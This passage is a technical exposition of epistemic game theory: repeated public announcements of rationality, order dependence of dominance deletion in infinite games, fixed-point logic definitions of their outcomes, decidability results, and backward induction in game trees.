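Some games need far more than one extra round. In an example by Chen and colleagues, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. Picking 1 always gives a payoff of 1. Any other number gives a payoff of 2 if it comes later than the opponent's number, and 0 otherwise. "Later" refers to an order, different from the usual numerical one, in which 1 comes last and every non-empty set of numbers has an earliest member. Set theory guarantees that such an order exists.

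The earliest number always gives a payoff of 0, so 1 strictly dominates it. Once both players have dropped it, the same is true of the next number. Each round removes one number from each player's options. Because there are uncountably many numbers (too many to list as first, second, third and so on), the process needs uncountably many rounds to reach the equilibrium, where both players pick 1. WR and SR delete the same numbers at every stage, since each number other than 1 is a best response to any earlier one.

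Eliminating weakly dominated strategies can also require stages beyond ω. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) gives the example of an infinite version of the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue.

### Two theorems for arbitrary games

Van Benthem proved that, in finite games, announcing WR matches deleting strictly dominated actions. Apt and Zvesper extend the method to games with any number of actions and to any standard of optimality. Their theorems assume that the players start from the full game model and all speak at once in every round.

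The theorem on optimality concerns the announcement "my action is optimal in the current game". Let T be the rule that deletes every player's non-optimal actions, T^∞ the game left when repeating T changes nothing more, and M(G) the full game model of a game G. Then

#(optimality, M(G)) = M(T^∞).

The theorem places no condition on the standards. They may be local or global, they need not be monotone, and they may differ between players, so A may avoid strictly dominated actions while E plays only best responses. The proof compares the stages one by one, as in the finite case, but it must also cover limit stages such as ω. At these stages, a profile has survived all earlier rounds exactly when each of its actions has, so the remaining worlds again form a complete table.

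The theorem on rationality gives the same result for players who judge their actions by what they know. It also assumes that the players' knowledge is that of the full game model and that the standards satisfy condition A, as the global standards do.

Neither theorem guarantees that any world will be left. In the number game, announcing SR and deleting actions that are never best responses give the same result at every stage, and both end with nothing left. The theorems also don't cover cases where the players take turns or delete only some of the actions they could.

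### How the order can matter for strict dominance

SR gives a monotone operator, so its limit does not depend on the order of announcements in infinite games either, provided the players continue for as long as necessary. The limit of WR may depend on the order. Its order independence in finite games relies on every dominated action being dominated by some undominated action, and in an infinite game every dominating action may itself be dominated.

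Suppose that A can choose s or any number x strictly between 0 and 1:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| s | A 2, E 0 | A 0, E 1 |
| x | A x, E 0 | A x, E 1 |

Each x is strictly dominated by any larger x, and E's action L is strictly dominated by R. If A announces WR first, the announcement deletes every x and leaves only s, which survives because it is A's best action against L. E's announcement of WR then deletes L. At (s, R), A has no alternatives left, so WR is true and the process stops.

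If E speaks first, the announcement eliminates L. Against R, every x is better for A than s, and larger values of x are better still. WR is therefore false for A at every remaining world, and A's announcement leaves no worlds. If both speak together, (s, R) survives. A and E could therefore disagree about the outcome even though both rely only on strict dominance. Under a global version of WR, deleted actions would still count against s, and every order would leave no worlds.

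Martin Dufwenberg and Mark Stegeman examined such failures in 2002. In one of their examples, a single player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is dominated by any larger one, so deleting all dominated numbers at once leaves nothing, whereas deleting all except 1/2 leaves 1/2 undominated. They also found that the procedure could fail to end, partly because they allowed no stages beyond ω, and that it could leave a profile that is an equilibrium of the reduced game but not of the original.

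Best responses raise the same problem if players compare only the remaining actions. Apt illustrates this with two firms that each set a price p above 0 and up to 100. The firm with the lower price sells 100 − p units at no cost, and the firms split the profit if their prices are equal. The best response to a price above 50 is 50. A price of 50 or less has no best response, because the other firm wants to undercut it by as little as possible and there is no smallest undercut. One joint announcement of SR therefore leaves only (50, 50), where each firm earns 1,250.

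A price of 49 would earn 2,499 against 50, so a second announcement of SR deletes (50, 50) too. Under the local version, the firms have no other prices left to compare, so (50, 50) stays. But if the firms begin by deleting only the prices above 50, no remaining price is a best response to any other, and the local version also leaves no profiles.

### Conditions that restore a unique outcome

Dufwenberg and Stegeman restored uniqueness by restricting the games. They required each player's set of actions to be compact. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. They also required each player's payoff to be upper semicontinuous in that player's own action, which means that if a sequence of actions approaches a limit, the payoff at the limit cannot be lower than the level the payoffs approach.

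Under these conditions, if some order of deletion ends by stage ω with a non-empty game, every other order that ends by then gives the same result. If the payoffs are continuous in everyone's actions, exactly one such result exists, and it is non-empty. Apt's *Order Independence and Rationalizability* (2005) proves order independence for the deletion of never-best responses in the same classes of games.

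The conditions work because they ensure that every strictly dominated action is strictly dominated by an action that is itself undominated. Suppose b strictly dominates a. The actions that do at least as well as b against every remaining combination of opponents' actions form a compact set. Against any fixed combination, some action in this set has the highest payoff. That action strictly dominates a because it always does at least as well as b. Nothing strictly dominates it, because a strictly better action would also belong to the set and have a higher payoff against the fixed combination.

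Chen and colleagues instead use the global comparison and let the players continue for as many stages as necessary. This gives a unique outcome in every game. The outcome contains every Nash equilibrium, and its profiles are exactly those that players could choose with common knowledge that nobody plays a strictly dominated action. For compact games with upper semicontinuous payoffs, it matches any outcome that Dufwenberg and Stegeman's procedure reaches.

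The outcome can still contain profiles that are equilibria of the reduced game but not of the original. In one of Chen and colleagues' games, every number below 1/2 is dominated by a larger number below 1/2, so all of these numbers are deleted. The remaining numbers, from 1/2 to 1, all give a payoff of 1 against one another, so every remaining profile is an equilibrium of the reduced game. But against an opponent who plays between 2/3 and 5/6, a deleted number x would give a payoff of 1 + x. No best response to such an opponent exists in the original game, since x can always be closer to 1/2. Chen and colleagues prove that the reduced game has exactly the original equilibria if and only if best responses exist in the original game at every equilibrium of the reduced one.

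Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, identifies exactly when players can use the simpler local comparison and get the same result. The condition applies to every table where local deletion has stopped. If any original actions strictly dominate an action in the table, at least one of those dominating actions must be undominated among all the original actions. That undominated action could never have been deleted, so it would still be in the table and local deletion could continue. Since deletion has stopped, no dominated action can be left. The condition holds in finite games, in compact games with upper semicontinuous payoffs, and in quasisupermodular games, where, roughly, higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others.

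Local deletion can give a different result from global deletion even when all orders of local deletion agree. In Crescenzi's counterexample, A chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5, … and 1, while E chooses from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, … and 1. Each player gets the smaller of the two chosen numbers, except that both get 0 if both choose 1. At first, only A's 0 is strictly dominated. Deleting it makes E's 1/2 dominated, then A's 2/3, then E's 3/4, and so on. Only one deletion is possible at each step, so there is only one order, and it leaves just (1, 1) at stage ω. Local deletion stops there, although both players get 0 and either could get more by switching to any of their positive numbers below 1. Global deletion removes this profile too.

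## Defining the outcome in fixed-point logic

So far, we have checked whether a profile survives by carrying out the announcements, which means working through one smaller model after another, and in some infinite games through infinitely many. A single formula true at exactly the surviving worlds of the original model would make this unnecessary. We could evaluate it in the nine-world model of the running game without deleting any worlds. We could also combine it with other formulas to ask what holds in every game, for example whether a Nash equilibrium always survives.

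Van Benthem gives such a formula for SR. Formulas for other statements may need a stronger logic, and the choice of logic affects which of these general questions an algorithm can answer.

### The formula for SR

The formula belongs to the modal mu-calculus, which adds operators for fixed points to modal logic, the family that includes epistemic logic. Bradfield and Walukiewicz, in *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, credit it with an exceptional balance between what it can express and how well algorithms can handle it. For two players, the worlds that survive repeated SR are those that satisfy

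νp·(⟨E⟩(B_E ∧ p) ∧ ⟨A⟩(B_A ∧ p)).

Here p stands for a set of worlds. When p is the set X, the worlds where the part after the dot is true form a set F(X). The operator ν (nu) gives the greatest fixed point of F, and μ (mu) gives the least, which we reach by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. The mu-calculus allows these operators only where p is never under a negation. Enlarging p then cannot make the formula false at a world where it was true, so F is monotone and both fixed points exist.

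The formula describes the largest set of worlds such that, at every world in the set, each player (E and A) considers possible some world in the set where that player's action is a best response.

To compute this set in the running game, we start with all nine worlds as p. E's links run along columns and A's along rows, so at each stage we keep the worlds whose column contains a world in p where B_E holds and whose row contains a world in p where B_A holds.

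| Worlds in p | Columns with a B_E inside p | Rows with a B_A inside p | Worlds in the next p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, b | d, e, f | 6 |
| 6 | a, b | d, e | 4 |
| 4 | a | d, e | 2 |
| 2 | a | d | 1: (d, a) |
| 1 | a | d | 1: (d, a) |

The numbers match the rounds of SR, but the model keeps all nine worlds and only p shrinks. For example, row f drops out at the second stage because B_A holds in that row only at (f, c), which is no longer in p. In a finite table with m rows and n columns, p can shrink at most m + n − 2 times, since each change removes at least one row or column and at least one row and one column remain. The running game reaches this maximum, which is four for its table.

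The formula also makes some general proofs very short. To show that a world survives, it is enough to name one set that contains the world and has the property just described. If both players are playing best responses at s, the set {s} will do, because players never rule out the actual world. So

(B_A ∧ B_E) → νp·(⟨E⟩(B_E ∧ p) ∧ ⟨A⟩(B_A ∧ p))

is true at every world of every epistemic model, which means that repeated SR never deletes a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the four worlds of the loop form such a set together, although none of them does so alone.

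Van Benthem remarks that WR allows a similar analysis. One way is to add a basic fact Nᵢˣ, "switching to x would leave i no better off", and require ⟨i⟩(Nᵢˣ ∧ p) for every player i and action x. This is the global version of WR, which gives the same result as the local one when the players start from the full table of a finite game. The formula for WR grows with the number of actions, whereas the one for SR is the same for all two-player games.

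A formula of this kind describes the outcome, and its stages provide a procedure for finding it. In *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics*, van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010) make the same point about backward induction.

### Statements that contain "knows"

To treat other announcements in this way, we need to express "φ is true in what is left of the model" by a formula evaluated in the original model. We do this by relativizing φ to p, the set of worlds still present, replacing every ⟨i⟩ψ with ⟨i⟩(p ∧ ψ) and every Kᵢψ with Kᵢ(p → ψ), so that both operators consider only the remaining worlds. The result, written (φ)ᵖ, is true at a remaining world of the original model exactly when φ is true there in the smaller model.

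For SR, this produces the two conjuncts of the formula above. In general, it produces a formula that the mu-calculus does not allow after ν, because p → ψ means "not p, or ψ", which negates p. For example, ⟨i⟩Kᵢq becomes ⟨i⟩(p ∧ Kᵢ(p → q)).

The small game used earlier for weak dominance, where both players get 1 everywhere except for 0 at (D, R), shows what can go wrong. The players together announce that they avoid weakly dominated actions. With only one alternative for each player, i's part is "I know that my action is at least as good as the other, or I think it possible that it is better." Relativized to p, it becomes

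Kᵢ(p → my action is at least as good) ∨ ⟨i⟩(p ∧ my action is better).

If p contains all four worlds, this holds for both players only at (U, L). But the formula is true at all four worlds if p is {(U, L)}. At (D, L), for instance, no world in A's row is in p, so "A knows that if p, then D is at least as good" is vacuously true. The stages would therefore alternate forever between all four worlds and {(U, L)}.

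The remedy is to let p lose worlds but never regain them. At every stage we compute where (φ)ᵖ is true and keep only the worlds that were already in p:

F*(X) = {s : (φ)ᵖ is true at s when p stands for X} ∩ X.

With limit stages treated as before, the sets eventually stop changing, whether or not the operator is monotone. The set where they stop is called an inflationary fixed point, after the mirror-image version, which starts from the empty set and only adds worlds. In the small game, the first stage is now all four worlds, and every later stage is {(U, L)}. Van Benthem proves in this way that every announcement limit is an inflationary fixed point. When the operator is monotone, the extra intersection removes nothing, so the result is the ordinary greatest fixed point.

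The operator is monotone for the "thinks it possible" statements discussed earlier, which logicians call existential. In *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, Yamada (2026) adds the converse, that any statement of epistemic logic whose announcement is monotone in every model is equivalent to an existential one.

For some announcements, no formula of the plain mu-calculus defines the limit. Dawar, Grädel and Kreutzer (2004) answered an early version of van Benthem's article by showing, in *Inflationary Fixed Points in Modal Logics*, that modal logic with inflationary fixed points can express more than the mu-calculus. There had been some reason to hope otherwise, because in first-order logic one can rewrite every formula with inflationary fixed points using only ordinary least fixed points. According to Kreutzer and Lange, in *Inflationary and Higher-Order Least Fixpoints*, Gurevich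 and Shelah proved this for finite structures, and Kreutzer extended it to all structures.

### What an algorithm can decide

Computing the announcement limit of any statement in a given finite model is routine, because there are at most as many effective rounds as worlds. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some model, is harder. An algorithm for satisfiability would also determine whether a formula is a general law, since a formula is true at every world of every model exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

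Van Benthem adds formulas #(ψ) to the language, which are true at the worlds in the announcement limit of ψ, and asks whether the logic remains decidable. It does for existential ψ, such as SR, because the limits are then definable in the mu-calculus, which is decidable, including when the links are equivalence relations.

The result applies to epistemic models in general, where B_A and B_E may be true at any worlds. It does not provide an algorithm for laws that hold specifically in full game models. Over the class of all full game models, finite and infinite, common knowledge is enough to make the logic undecidable, and the mu-calculus can define common knowledge as νp·(φ ∧ K_A p ∧ K_E p).

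For arbitrary statements, van Benthem's method leads to modal logic with inflationary fixed points, which Dawar and colleagues proved undecidable. Their result doesn't settle the question about #, which uses only part of this logic, because part of an undecidable logic may be decidable.

Miller and Moss (2005) examined a closely related operator in *The Undecidability of Iterated Modal Relativization*. Their formula [φ*]ψ means that ψ holds after any finite number of truthful announcements of φ. A world therefore satisfies [φ*]φ exactly when it survives every finite round. These worlds make up #(φ) in a finite model, but may not in an infinite one. For example, in Apt's game with the extra action −1, the profile (−1, −1) satisfies [SR*]SR, although the announcement at stage ω deletes it.

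They prove undecidability for three small languages. In two of them, the central announcement is D, "some world is accessible from here", which deletes the worlds from which no world is accessible. Their proofs use a tiling problem that no algorithm can solve. The problem is to decide whether a given set of domino types can cover an infinite quarter-plane so that neighbouring dominoes match and one chosen type appears infinitely often in the bottom row.

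In the first of these proofs, the model contains an endless line of worlds, one for each column of the plane, and each world has a side branch for every row. The branch for row m, counting from zero, is m + 1 worlds long and carries its domino on its first world. Each announcement of D shortens every branch by one world. After m announcements, only the first world of the branch for row m is left, and a formula can be used to identify it as an end point and check its domino. Repeating one simple announcement thus makes counting possible, and the resulting sentence is satisfiable exactly when the tiling exists.

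These languages are undecidable, and no algorithm can even list all their valid formulas, so they have no complete set of axioms of the usual kind. If only finite models are allowed, an algorithm can check them one by one and will find one that satisfies a given formula if there is one, but no algorithm can always recognise that there is none.

| Language | Links between worlds | Decidable? | Source |
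|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, common knowledge and single announcements | Any | Yes | Earlier work reported by Miller and Moss |
| Dynamic epistemic logic with #(ψ) for existential ψ | Equivalence relations | Yes | van Benthem |
| Modal logic with inflationary fixed points | Any | No | Dawar and colleagues |
| Knowledge, common knowledge and repeated D, without basic facts | Any | No | Miller and Moss |
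| Knowledge, basic facts and two particular repeated announcements | Any | No | Miller and Moss |
| Knowledge, basic facts, single announcements and repeated D | Any | No | Miller and Moss |
| One agent's knowledge, with announcements that one can test, choose between, combine and repeat | Equivalence relation | Yes | Li and Wang (2026), reported by Yamada |

The three proofs by Miller and Moss do not carry over directly to players' knowledge. In an epistemic model every world is accessible from itself, so D is true everywhere and announcing it deletes nothing. The two announcements in their second language also delete nothing, because they have the form "if this is a world of a certain kind, some world is accessible from here". Miller and Moss also leave open whether the logic of repeated D is decidable without common knowledge or other announcements.

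None of these results fully settles van Benthem's question, which concerns #(ψ) for arbitrary ψ and several players whose links are equivalence relations. His own answer for existential statements matters most for SR.

### Which announcements become common knowledge

In the article, van Benthem also asks which statements always become common knowledge after a single truthful announcement. These are exactly the statements that logicians call successful, meaning that they are still true after any truthful announcement of them. If φ is successful, it is true at every world that remains after the announcement, so it is common knowledge.

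An algorithm can decide whether a given statement is successful, because the reduction axioms turn "φ is still true after its announcement" into an ordinary formula about knowledge. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, report van Benthem's proof that for one agent this check is coNP-complete, about as hard as checking whether a formula of propositional logic is always true. For several agents it is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be harder. The remaining problem is to recognise successful statements by their form.

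If a statement uses only basic facts, negated basic facts, "and", "or" and "knows", it is successful because deleting worlds cannot make it false. Many other statements are also successful. Holliday and Icard fully characterized the successful statements for one agent who always knows what they do and do not know.

The first step is to rewrite the statement as a disjunction of cases. Each case combines plain facts α with claims about what the agent knows and claims of the form ⟨⟩γ, "the agent thinks γ possible". Suppose the announcement consists of a single case. The worlds the agent cannot tell apart agree on everything the agent knows or thinks possible, so among them the announcement deletes just the worlds where α is false. Afterwards, ⟨⟩γ remains true only if α and γ were both true in one of these worlds. The case therefore fails to be successful exactly when, for one of its γ, it allows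 the agent to know that α and γ are never both true.

In "this is the road, but you don't know it", α is "this is the road" and γ is "this is not the road", so the two can never be true together and the statement is always self-refuting. The statement p ∧ ⟨⟩q, "p is true and you think q possible", usually remains true, but it becomes false if the agent knew that q excludes p. Holliday and Icard call such cases Moorean, after G. E. Moore's puzzle about the sentence "p is true but I do not believe p", and prove that every unsuccessful statement about one such agent contains at least one such case.

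The converse fails, because when one case becomes false another may become true. Van Benthem's pair of statements whose limits do not overlap is an example. The stronger one is equivalent to p ∧ (Kp ∨ ⟨⟩q). It contains the Moorean case p ∧ ⟨⟩q, but it is successful, since after the announcement only p-worlds remain and the agent knows p. The weaker one adds "or p and q are both false". This keeps some worlds where p is false, so the agent may still not know p after the last q-world is removed. Holliday and Icard use this formula as an example of a disguised Moorean statement. An appendix to their paper adds the conditions needed to separate such pairs.

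With several players, statements such as SR can be unsuccessful for other reasons. "E is strongly rational" is successful on its own, because a world that makes ⟨E⟩B_E true also satisfies the statement and so survives the announcement. The same is true for A. But the joint statement is unsuccessful, because the world that justifies A's action may be one where E is not strongly rational, which the announcement removes. If SR were successful, players would learn nothing by repeating it.

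*Characterizing Successful Formulas* gives an even simpler example, a statement of the form "A knows that E thinks p possible", which contains no "and". Suppose there are four worlds, with p true at the first and third. A cannot tell the first from the second, or the third from the fourth, and E cannot tell the second from the third. The statement is true only at the first two worlds, since at the fourth E knows that p is false. Announcing it deletes the third and fourth worlds. At the second world, E thought p possible only because of the third, so the statement is now false at both remaining worlds. If p is B_E, the statement is "A knows that E is strongly rational".

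In *Characterizing Successful Formulas*, Saraf and Sourabh (2012) classify statements made of a string of "knows" and "thinks it possible" in front of a plain fact that could be true or false. If no agent occurs twice in the string, the statement is unsuccessful exactly when a "thinks it possible" comes anywhere after a "knows". This rule can fail when an agent is repeated. For example, K₁⟨2⟩K₁p is successful even though ⟨2⟩ comes after K₁. They describe the general problem for several agents as open, and the review of earlier work in Yamada (November 2026) lists no solution.

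### How many rounds a statement can need

The article also asks about statements that are self-fulfilling in every model. Must there be a fixed number of rounds after which such a statement has always become common knowledge? For finite models, which van Benthem assumes unless he indicates otherwise, the answer is no. Consider this statement about A and E:

"Neither of us knows whether p, or A knows that E knows whether p, or E knows that A knows whether p."

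Every non-empty model has a world where the statement is true. Suppose it were false everywhere, and take any world. One of the players, say E, knows whether p there. A does not know that E knows, so A considers possible a world v where E does not know whether p. At v, A must therefore be the one who knows. E does not know that A knows, so at v E considers possible a world x where A does not know whether p. At x, E must know. But E cannot tell v from x, so E would also know at v, which is a contradiction. Announcing the statement therefore never deletes every world, and in a finite model the limit is never empty.

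Yet the number of rounds has no bound. A row of 2n + 1 worlds takes n rounds if p is alternately true and false along the row and the links between neighbouring worlds belong alternately to A and E. At the inner worlds neither player knows whether p, so the statement is true. At each end, one player knows whether p but the other is unsure whether the first player knows, so the statement is false. Each announcement therefore deletes only the two end worlds, until a single world remains, where the statement is common knowledge.

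The statement is not self-fulfilling in an infinite row that has a first world but no last one, because the announcements delete one world after another and no worlds are left at stage ω. Yamada proves that if every model, infinite ones included, stops changing after finitely many announcements of a statement, then one fixed number of rounds is enough for all models. This result does not cover statements that are self-fulfilling in all models but take infinitely many rounds in some of them.

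Repeatedly announcing a self-refuting statement can take arbitrarily many stages to remove every world. Yamada constructs a single formula that, for every ordinal above zero, has a model that stops changing at exactly that stage. Whenever this formula is true at some world, announcing it deletes at least one world, so its limit is always empty.

Yamada also identifies the statements that are self-refuting in every model as those that can never be both true and common knowledge. For announcements that delete worlds, this is because the statement is common knowledge in any non-empty limit. Conversely, if a statement is true and common knowledge at some world, the worlds reachable from there form a model that announcing it leaves unchanged. "This is the road, but you don't know it" can never be common knowledge, so it refutes itself in every model. The Muddy Children's "none of us knows" does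 not refute itself in every model, because it is true and common knowledge before their father speaks.

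## Applying the method to game trees

In all the games so far, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choices. In chess and many other games, they take turns and see every earlier move. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree and call it an extensive game with perfect information. Play starts at the root. At each position where the game can continue, one player chooses the next move, and each end position gives every player a payoff.

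Backward induction solves a finite game tree from its last moves to its first, choosing the mover's best option at each step. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant use this game, in which A moves first:

| Turn | Player | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Stop at x: A 1, E 0 | Go on to turn 2 |
| 2 | E | Stop at y: A 0, E 5 | Go on to turn 3 |
| 3 | A | Stop at z: A 6, E 4 | Stop at u: A 5, E 5 |

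At turn 3, A prefers 6 to 5 and would choose z. At turn 2, E would therefore get 4 by continuing and 5 by stopping, so E would stop. That would leave A with 0, so at turn 1 A ends the game for a payoff of 1, although both players would have done better at z or u.

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, the theorem holds for finite games without relevant ties, where no player is indifferent between outcomes they have to choose between. Like the older results about strategic games, the theorem assumes this common knowledge.

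### Announcing that nobody has made a dominated move

The worlds are now the positions in the tree, seven in this example. A move is strictly dominated if its best possible outcome is worse for the player than the worst possible outcome of another available move. The players repeatedly announce that no player has made a strictly dominated move on the way to the current position.

| Announcement | Dominated move | Payoffs compared | Positions deleted | Positions left |
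|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's move to u | A gets 5 instead of 6 | u | 6 |
| 2 | E's move to turn 3 | E gets 4 instead of 5 | Turn 3, z | 4 |
| 3 | A's move to turn 2 | A gets 0 instead of 1 | Turn 2, y | 2 |

Only the root and x remain, so A ends the game at once. E's move to turn 3 survives the first announcement because it could still lead to u, where E gets 5, the same as at y. This is a relevant tie, but it is harmless because A would never choose u. If u gave E 4.5 instead, continuing would be worse for E than stopping, whatever A did later, so the first announcement would delete turn 3 and both its outcomes. A second announcement would then complete the solution. Van Benthem notes that announcements can be faster than backward induction in this way but always reach the same solution.

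Van Benthem and Gheerbrant proved that, in any finite game tree, the announcement limit is exactly the subtree found by backward induction. The theorem also covers games with ties, if one uses the cautious version of backward induction described below.

Here, unlike in the full game models, players at a position consider possible only the positions that can still follow it. At turn 2, they consider y, z and u possible but not x, which can no longer be reached. In *Modeling Reasoning in a Social Setting*, van Benthem (2012) points out that the relation behind this kind of knowledge runs only forwards in time, so it is not an equivalence relation. From the root, players can reach every position still in the tree, so the statement is common knowledge at the root once it is true at all of these positions.

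The statement is always true at the root, because nobody has moved yet, so the limit is never empty. For the same reason, the statement would be uninformative if it were only about the root, so the announcement has to be about whichever position play will reach. Van Benthem's 2007 version makes this explicit by describing whole branches of the tree: at every stage of a branch, the player whose turn it was did not choose a dominated move.

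The limit leaves out part of the solution. A stops because E would stop at turn 2, but turn 2 is no longer in the tree. To keep this information, van Benthem and Gheerbrant weaken the statement to "No player made a dominated move in the last step to this position." In the example, announcing this repeatedly deletes u, then turn 3, then turn 2, and leaves the root, x, y and z. These positions no longer form a connected tree, but y shows that E would stop at turn 2, and z shows what A would choose at turn 3.

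### The same solution as a fixed point

The weakened statement also makes it easy to see why the theorem is true. Backward induction can delete moves instead of positions. All moves start active, and in each round every dominated move becomes passive. When players compare moves, they consider only outcomes that active moves can still reach.

Exactly one move leads to each position other than the root, so a set of moves corresponds to a set of positions. At the start, all moves are active and all positions are present. Suppose that after some number of rounds the active moves lead to exactly the positions that remain, apart from the root. The next announcement deletes the positions to which a dominated move leads, and the next round makes those same moves passive. The two procedures therefore match at every stage. In the example, the number of active moves falls from 6 to 5, 4 and 3, while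 the number of positions falls from 7 to 6, 5 and 4. (For the match to hold in every tree, two positions must still count as alternatives after the position where the player chose between them has gone.)

The moves still active at the end are also a greatest fixed point. They form the largest set of moves such that, for each move in the set and each alternative to it, the mover likes some outcome of the move at least as much as some outcome of the alternative, when all later play uses only moves from the set.

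Adding moves to the set can only add outcomes, which makes it easier to find the two outcomes that the property requires. The operator is therefore monotone, as it was for SR, and the order of deletion does not matter. The players can work upwards from the end of the tree, test every move in each round, or delete dominated moves one at a time.

Van Benthem and Gheerbrant write this definition in first-order logic with fixed points, because it has to compare end positions on different branches. If the players can only win or lose, the modal mu-calculus is enough. Van Benthem defines the positions from which E can force a win by

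νp·((end ∧ win_E) ∨ (turn_E ∧ ⟨move⟩p) ∨ (turn_A ∧ [move]p)).

The formula holds at an end position if E has won there. It holds at E's turn if some move leads to a position in p, and at A's turn if every move does. The computation starts by treating every position as a win for E and then corrects this from the end of the tree upwards. The same computation gives a short proof that one of the two players has a winning strategy in any such finite game. This result is known as Zermelo's theorem and goes back to a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

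### When players are indifferent

If a player has two equally good moves, backward induction has to make an assumption about which one the player will choose. In this example from van Benthem and Gheerbrant, A moves first and E has no preference between any of the outcomes:

| A's move | What A gets, depending on E's choice |
|---|---|
| Left | 1 or 4 |
| Right | 2 or 3 |

A common numerical rule gives each of A's moves the value of its worst outcome, here 1 for left and 2 for right, so A goes right. Van Benthem (2008), in *Decisions, Actions, and Games, a Logical Perspective*, calls this a worst-case assumption about the opponent. If A instead expects E to choose A's best outcome, left is worth 4 and right is worth 3, so A goes left. In the cautious version, a move is strictly dominated only if every outcome of the other move is better than all of its own. Neither move meets that condition,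 so announcing that nobody has made a strictly dominated move deletes nothing.

All three versions follow van Benthem and colleagues' maxim of not playing a move when you have another whose outcomes you prefer. They differ over what it means to prefer one set of outcomes to another. *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (2017) similarly points out that backward induction in general relies on an assumption about the players that is not part of the neutral mathematics of the game.

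The cautious version can seem too cautious. Suppose A can stop and get 1, or continue and let E, who is indifferent, choose whether A gets 1 or 4. A loses nothing by continuing, but neither the cautious version nor the worst-outcome version rules out stopping. Players would have to use a form of weak dominance to rule it out.

A set of acceptable moves can also fail to show which of the players' choices go together. In an example that van Benthem and Gheerbrant credit to Cédric Dégremont, A can stop with 1 or go on, and E, who is indifferent, then chooses whether A gets 3 or 0. The game has two equilibria. In one, A goes on and E would give A 3, and in the other, A stops and E would give A 0. Together, these equilibria use all four moves, but a set of all four also allows A to go on and get 0. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant say that their algorithm has A stop. This is true of the worst-outcome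 version, but the cautious version, which they adopt, keeps both of A's moves because 1 lies between 0 and 3.

Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, explains why ties cannot be dealt with by changing the payoffs very slightly. In his main example, the first player decides whether the second gets 1 or 0, and then the second decides whether the first gets 1 or 0, so neither can directly affect their own payoff. If the second player gives 1 only in return for 1, the first does best to give 1, and both get 1. If the second gives 1 only in return for 0, the first does best to give 0, and the second gets 0. A tiny change in the second player's payoffs could produce either policy, and so determine whether that player gets 1 or 0.

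Megiddo instead suggests that players break ties based on how the other player has treated them. This departs from backward induction, which judges a move only by what can happen after it. Without such a rule, both the cautious and the worst-outcome versions keep every move in Megiddo's game.

### Why comparing worst outcomes is harder to define

The worst-outcome version also behaves differently as a procedure. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant show this with a game in which A chooses left or right and E then chooses an outcome:

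| A's move | E's options |
|---|---|
| Left | A 1, E 1; or A 3, E 4 |
| Right | A 2, E 3; or A 2, E 3; or A 3, E 2 |

A should go left, because E would then choose the outcome that gives E 4 and A 3. On the right, E would choose one of the outcomes that give A 2. In the full tree, however, left looks worse because A's worst outcome there is 1, compared with 2 on the right. If the players delete left in the first round, they cannot restore it once E's choices are clear, and A ends up with 2 instead of 3.

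The cautious version avoids this mistake. In the first round it rejects the options that E would not choose. It keeps both of A's moves, because each has an outcome at least as good for A as some outcome of the other. In the second round, left gives A 3 and right gives A 2, so it rejects right.

The logical reason is that the worst-outcome version requires every outcome of the chosen move to be at least as good as some outcome of each alternative. Adding moves to the set can add a bad outcome and violate this requirement, so the operator is not monotone. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant's direct definition therefore uses inflationary fixed points. It keeps a second set for the part of the tree that is already settled, which prevents the procedure from evaluating a move too early. In first-order logic, one can rewrite the definition with ordinary fixed points, but its stages may then no longer match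 those of the algorithm.

In a finite tree, one can also recompute the set of acceptable moves from scratch in each round instead of only deleting moves. After k rounds, the set is correct at every position at most k moves from the end, whatever set one started with. Announcements can only delete moves, so they require a more carefully chosen statement. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant report that Gheerbrant's 2010 dissertation derives such a statement from the worst-outcome condition.

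### Cooperative rationality

The players can also announce something other than ordinary rationality. Van Benthem tries this on a short version of the Centipede, a well-known game in which backward induction tells the first player to stop immediately, although both could gain by continuing:

| Turn | Player | Down | Across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A 1, E 0 | Go on to turn 2 |
| 2 | E | A 0, E 2 | Go on to turn 3 |
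| 3 | A | A 3, E 1 | A 2, E 3 |

The first announcement of ordinary rationality deletes the outcome reached by going across at turn 3, the second deletes turn 3 itself, and the third deletes turn 2. A then goes down at turn 1 and gets 1, while E gets 0.

Under van Benthem's alternative, cooperative rationality, players never choose a move if another move allows an outcome that both players prefer to every outcome that could follow the first. A's down move at turn 1 fails this test because it gives A 1 and E 0, and both players would do better with either outcome of turn 3, which A can make possible by continuing. E's down move also fails because the last outcome gives A 2 instead of 0 and E 3 instead of 2. Van Benthem describes the two moves as being deleted one after the other, but by his definition both already fail at the first announcement. At turn 3, neither outcome is better for both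 players, so both remain and further announcements change nothing.

| Statement announced | Positions at each stage | Outcomes left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rationality | 7, 6, 4, 2 | A 1, E 0 |
| Cooperative rationality | 7, 5 | A 3, E 1; or A 2, E 3 |

The players need to say more to select one of the remaining outcomes. Van Benthem suggests the announcement "I will repay favours", where a favour is a risk that someone has taken to get a better outcome for both. E has given up a guaranteed payoff of 2, and A could repay this by going across at turn 3, which gives E 3.

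If they announce ordinary rationality instead, A goes down at turn 3 and E gets only 1. E would have done better to go down at turn 2, but the cooperative announcement has deleted that option, so E has no alternative left to compare under ordinary rationality. If they announce the two statements in the opposite order, ordinary rationality first reduces the game to A's immediate down move, and cooperative rationality then changes nothing.

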